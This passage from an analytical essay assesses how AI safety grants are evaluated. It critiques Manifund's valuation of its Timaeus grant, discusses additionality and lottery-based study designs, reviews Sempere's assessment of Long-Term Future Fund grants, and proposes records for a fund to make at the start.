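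A failed project can also be valuable if it changes a later decision. Suppose a £0.5 million seed project shows that an approach can't work, and the fund would otherwise have had a 30% chance of putting £10 million into it. The failed project saves £3 million on average. Funders often claim to have learned from failures, so a reviewer should ask which grant they made or refused as a result.

Small teams often change direction, so their original plans are a poor guide to what a grant achieved. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, one team describes writing software to check the designs of drug trials, then switching to AI safety after GPT-4 came out. A reviewer who looked only at the plan would miss the safety research. But crediting one small grant with everything the team did later would be too generous, especially since the team had another funder too.

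### Manifund's case for regranting

Manifund, the regranting platform, judges its portfolio by its best results. While raising money for another year of regranting, it argued that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program" (Manifund, 2026). It expects successes because part-time regrantors know people and ideas that a foundation's staff don't, and because their first $100,000 of grants will often be better than a professional's last $100,000. Manifund also finds it easier to recruit more regrantors, and give the good ones larger budgets, than to expand a foundation.

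Its main example is the research group Timaeus, which received $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023. The money paid for a six-month project to find out whether a new way of studying how AI models learn was worth pursuing. Timaeus merged in 2026 with Resolution, the non-profit that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus as if it were a start-up. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of the Resolution grant, or $32 million. The 20% is meant to be cautious, since roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. The $32 million is 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised from all its donors in 2023. Multiplying the original $143,000 by 53 gives $7.6 million, more than the regranting programme's entire budget to date of $5.2 million.

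Manifund assumes that all the donations in a year form one funding round, and that Timaeus "sells" the same share of itself every year. It leaves out that when a company sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller part of it. Timaeus raised money again in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If it sold a fifth of itself each time, the 2023 donors would keep 0.8³, or 51%, of their original share, and the stake would be worth $3.9 million. The stake is worth more than the regranting budget only if Timaeus sold less than about 12% a year.

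The result also depends on whether the conditional $52 million of the Resolution grant counts.

| Assumption | Multiple | Value of the $143,000 stake |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's calculation | 53 | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus gets half the credit instead of 20% | 133 | $19.1 million |
| Only Resolution's $108 million base counts | 36 | $5.15 million |
| Timaeus sells a fifth of itself each year | 27 | $3.9 million |
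| Base only, and a fifth sold each year | 18 | $2.6 million |

These corrections don't ruin Manifund's case, because even the lowest figure is many times the original grant. The bigger problem is that Manifund's method counts the $32 million as a return, when it is money that Coefficient Giving has agreed to spend. Unlike a start-up's shares, it carries no claim on future profits. The amount reflects Coefficient Giving's confidence and the cost of the research, not how much safer anyone has become. If Resolution achieves nothing, Manifund's method will still show a 53-fold gain, even though the 2023 grant will have helped to steer $32 million into failed research.

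Later funders weren't a fully independent check on the regrantors either. Manifund (2025) said that early public comments from two of its regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, probably helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Such comments help a new group if they are right, but here they meant that the second funder was partly relying on the first. Hubinger was also advising Timaeus by the time it announced its launch (Timaeus, 2023). He may have spotted the group early because he knew it well, but that is also why a reviewer would want someone else's opinion.

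Manifund would like people who make good early donations to gain more influence over later money. One reader suggested that a large funder who backs a project should repay the small funder who backed it first. This would probably get money to new teams faster, because small funders would no longer hold back hoping a larger one would pay. But it would also reward regrantors for guessing what Coefficient Giving will like, when much of their value comes from backing ideas that Coefficient Giving would miss.

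Manifund picked its winner in hindsight from a large portfolio. Its *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants to 201 projects by mid-2026, worth $5.1 million in total. The hindsight doesn't invalidate the comparison with the whole budget, because that comparison in effect counts every other grant as worthless. If the $7.6 million figure were sound, the programme would have paid for itself.

One hit among 201 projects is much weaker evidence about the next $5 million than about the money already spent, because it is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about one in 8,000 and one in 36. The rate could turn out higher than it looks now, since 146 of the grants date from April 2025 or later and have had little time to succeed.

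Some of Manifund's other examples rest on better evidence. One regrant of $190,000 paid for a set of 3,600 questions that test whether an AI model has dangerous knowledge, and Manifund says it became the standard test for research on removing such knowledge. Another, of $2,500, went to Neuronpedia. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use its tools for examining the inside of AI models. Use by other researchers is closer than a later grant to what a security funder wants, but it doesn't show that any model became safer.

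Reports to donors by Timaeus's co-founder also show what its grants produced. Hoogland (2026) called the first project a "major success", and the team did complete the two main analyses it had promised. In 2024 Timaeus asked for another $670,000 for four projects and received $80,680. It never started one project and didn't build the detector promised in another. The other two contributed to papers, one of them with funding from UK AISI. The second grant mostly failed when measured against its plan, though Timaeus had only an eighth of the money it wanted, but under Manifund's method it would look like an early investment in a great success.

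### What would have happened without the grant

The additionality of a grant is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. When Timaeus applied to Manifund in 2023, it had no other funding, but it had sent similar requests to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, which both approved them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $426,000 for Timaeus from its own round and $29,400 through Lightspeed, all in the second half of 2023. Timaeus would therefore probably have existed without Manifund, but its co-founder told Manifund that the early money let the group start "months earlier".

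Nobody knows how likely Timaeus was to collapse without the grant. Suppose the chance was 20%, and that otherwise Timaeus would have started three months later, a delay of about 8% of the three years between the grant and the merger. The grant then accounts for 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.08, or about 27%, of what Timaeus achieved. On Manifund's own valuation, that share is worth $2 million, or 14 times the grant. If there was no chance of collapse, the grant's share is worth $0.6 million, or about four times the grant.

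Manifund would give those three months more weight. It cites a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates its own research, so safety work that comes three months sooner could matter a great deal. But a head start in 2023 helps then only if the group is still further along than it would otherwise have been, and later hiring or funding delays could easily have erased the gain.

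If another donor would have paid, Manifund's grant also left that donor with more money for something else. The Survival and Flourishing Fund set its own grants after Lightspeed's to avoid giving too much to teams that had applied to both. When funders adjust to each other like this, part of a grant's benefit comes from whatever the other funder supports instead, which may be better or worse.

A fund with many applicants can estimate the effect of its grants, rather than guess about a single case, by comparing teams that just made the cut-off with teams that just missed it, as Howell did for American energy grants. To do that, it has to save the full ranking before deciding, avoid moving the cut-off to include a favourite, and follow the rejected teams for years.

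The funder can also hold a lottery among applicants whom reviewers can't rank against each other. Because only chance decides who wins, any later difference between winners and losers beyond what chance would produce is due to the grant. The comparison still holds if some losers find money elsewhere, since some winners would have done the same without the grant.

The effect of AI security grants is hard to measure because there are few grants and successes are rare. Suppose a grant raises a team's chance of a useful result from 10% to 19%, like the rise in venture funding that Howell found. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, a lottery study would need about 240 winners and 240 losers. A cut-off study would need more, because it also has to separate the effect of the grant from that of being a better applicant. If the Alignment Project had drawn its 60 winners at random from its 101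 shortlisted teams, the smallest rise it could have reliably detected would have been from 10% to about 33%.

A small lottery can still show whether winning a grant makes teams more likely to do the work they proposed. If 90% of winners and 50% of losers do it, twenty teams in each group are enough to detect the difference, and the fund would know within about a year. Finding out whether the work improved security would take much longer and require funders to combine their data. With twenty winners and twenty losers per round, reaching 240 of each would take twelve rounds, so several funders would have to agree in advance on what counts as a useful result.

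Interviewing rejected teams is the cheapest method. A year after a decision, the fund can ask each team whether it did the work anyway, how much smaller or later it was, and who paid. The 41 teams that the Alignment Project rejected at the last stage would be a good group to ask, and interviewing each for an hour would take about a week. The answers need some checking, because a team that hopes to apply again has a reason to say that rejection hurt it. Teams that broke up may not reply. The winners were presumably stronger and could have found other money more easily, so the interviews will tend to make the grants look more necessary than they were.

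None of this gives a comparison group for three targeted projects. Before it awards the money, the fund can instead ask independent engineers when they expect someone else to produce an equivalent defence. If a company releases one sooner than they predicted, the grant added less than the fund hoped. The fund should also follow the best applicant it turned down for each award. One rejected team is weak evidence, but the managers should know if it builds the same thing with other money.

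### Evaluations of AI safety grants

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried to judge 23 small grants from the outside by searching online for their results at least two years after the fund made them. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, including those from AI. The grants Sempere examined averaged about $35,000, and some had little to do with AI.

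| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. Another six, which received more than a third of the money, left little trace. If all six also met or beat expectations, the share would be 74%. Sempere first suspected that these projects had failed, but then followed up on some of them and found work that was unpublished or hard to find. Requiring a final report would have settled most of these cases with little effort.

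The ratings also depend on what the fund expected from each grant, which wasn't always clear because Sempere found the published reasons for some grants hard to follow. One $39,000 grant supported Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But Sempere points out that the views matter mainly if they lead to new researchers, donors or wider changes in society, which is much harder to measure.

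Sempere shared the individual ratings with some of the fund's managers but published only the totals and two examples, because a bad public review could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk. The £30 million fund could do the same with its seed grants. It has less reason to protect a £10 million project, because the project's future users need to know if it failed its test.

Giving What We Can, which advises donors, has evaluated funds rather than their individual grants. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), it recommended the Long-Term Future Fund because of its good applicants, its basic selection process and its ability to use more money. It also read the written reasoning behind a selection of grants from another fund, run by the grant adviser Longview Philanthropy (Giving What We Can, 2023). Checking how a funder decides makes sense when results take years, but a careful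 process can still produce poor grants. As of *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025), it planned to re-evaluate both funds but hadn't yet done so.

Large funders also publish their own successes. Coefficient Giving listed about ten in its 2025 appeal for more donors. They include Cybench, a test of AI models' hacking ability that is now regularly used in safety checks before release, and MATS, a training programme that says 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. The list doesn't include a count of failures or an estimate of how much would have happened without the funding. People who apply to MATS already want to work in the field, so many of that 80% would probably have done so without the programme.

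Manifund, Sempere and Coefficient Giving all looked only at teams that received money. Their evidence can show that small grants sometimes precede important work, but not how often the grants caused it. It is too early to judge the results of the Alignment Project, but evaluators could already start following the teams it turned down.

### Records to make at the start

FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* predict what AI safety grants will achieve. One forecast counts a success only if two separate official sources cite material that the grantee released after 1 August 2026. Another concerns a group of researchers who are already at work and will produce something whether or not the grant goes ahead, so the forecast has to start from what they would produce anyway rather than from zero.

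The £30 million fund could write a similar record for each targeted project and one for its seed grants as a whole. It should date each record, give a copy to someone outside the fund, and add later changes without deleting the original. The entries below are examples.

| What to record | One £10 million login program | Sixty seed grants of £0.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected probability of success | 25% | 2% each, and 70% for at least one if their assumptions are unrelated |
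| Rival uses of the money | Twenty more seed grants, with a 33% chance of at least one success | Three targeted projects, with a 58% chance of at least one success |
| Test | Independent attackers fail to get in, and two hosting companies install the program | At least one new defence stops independent attackers |
| Date of the test | 30 months after the first payment | Three years after the awards |
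| Condition for stopping | Attackers still get in at month 12 and the team has no credible fix | No more awards based on an assumption that three teams have separately found to be false |
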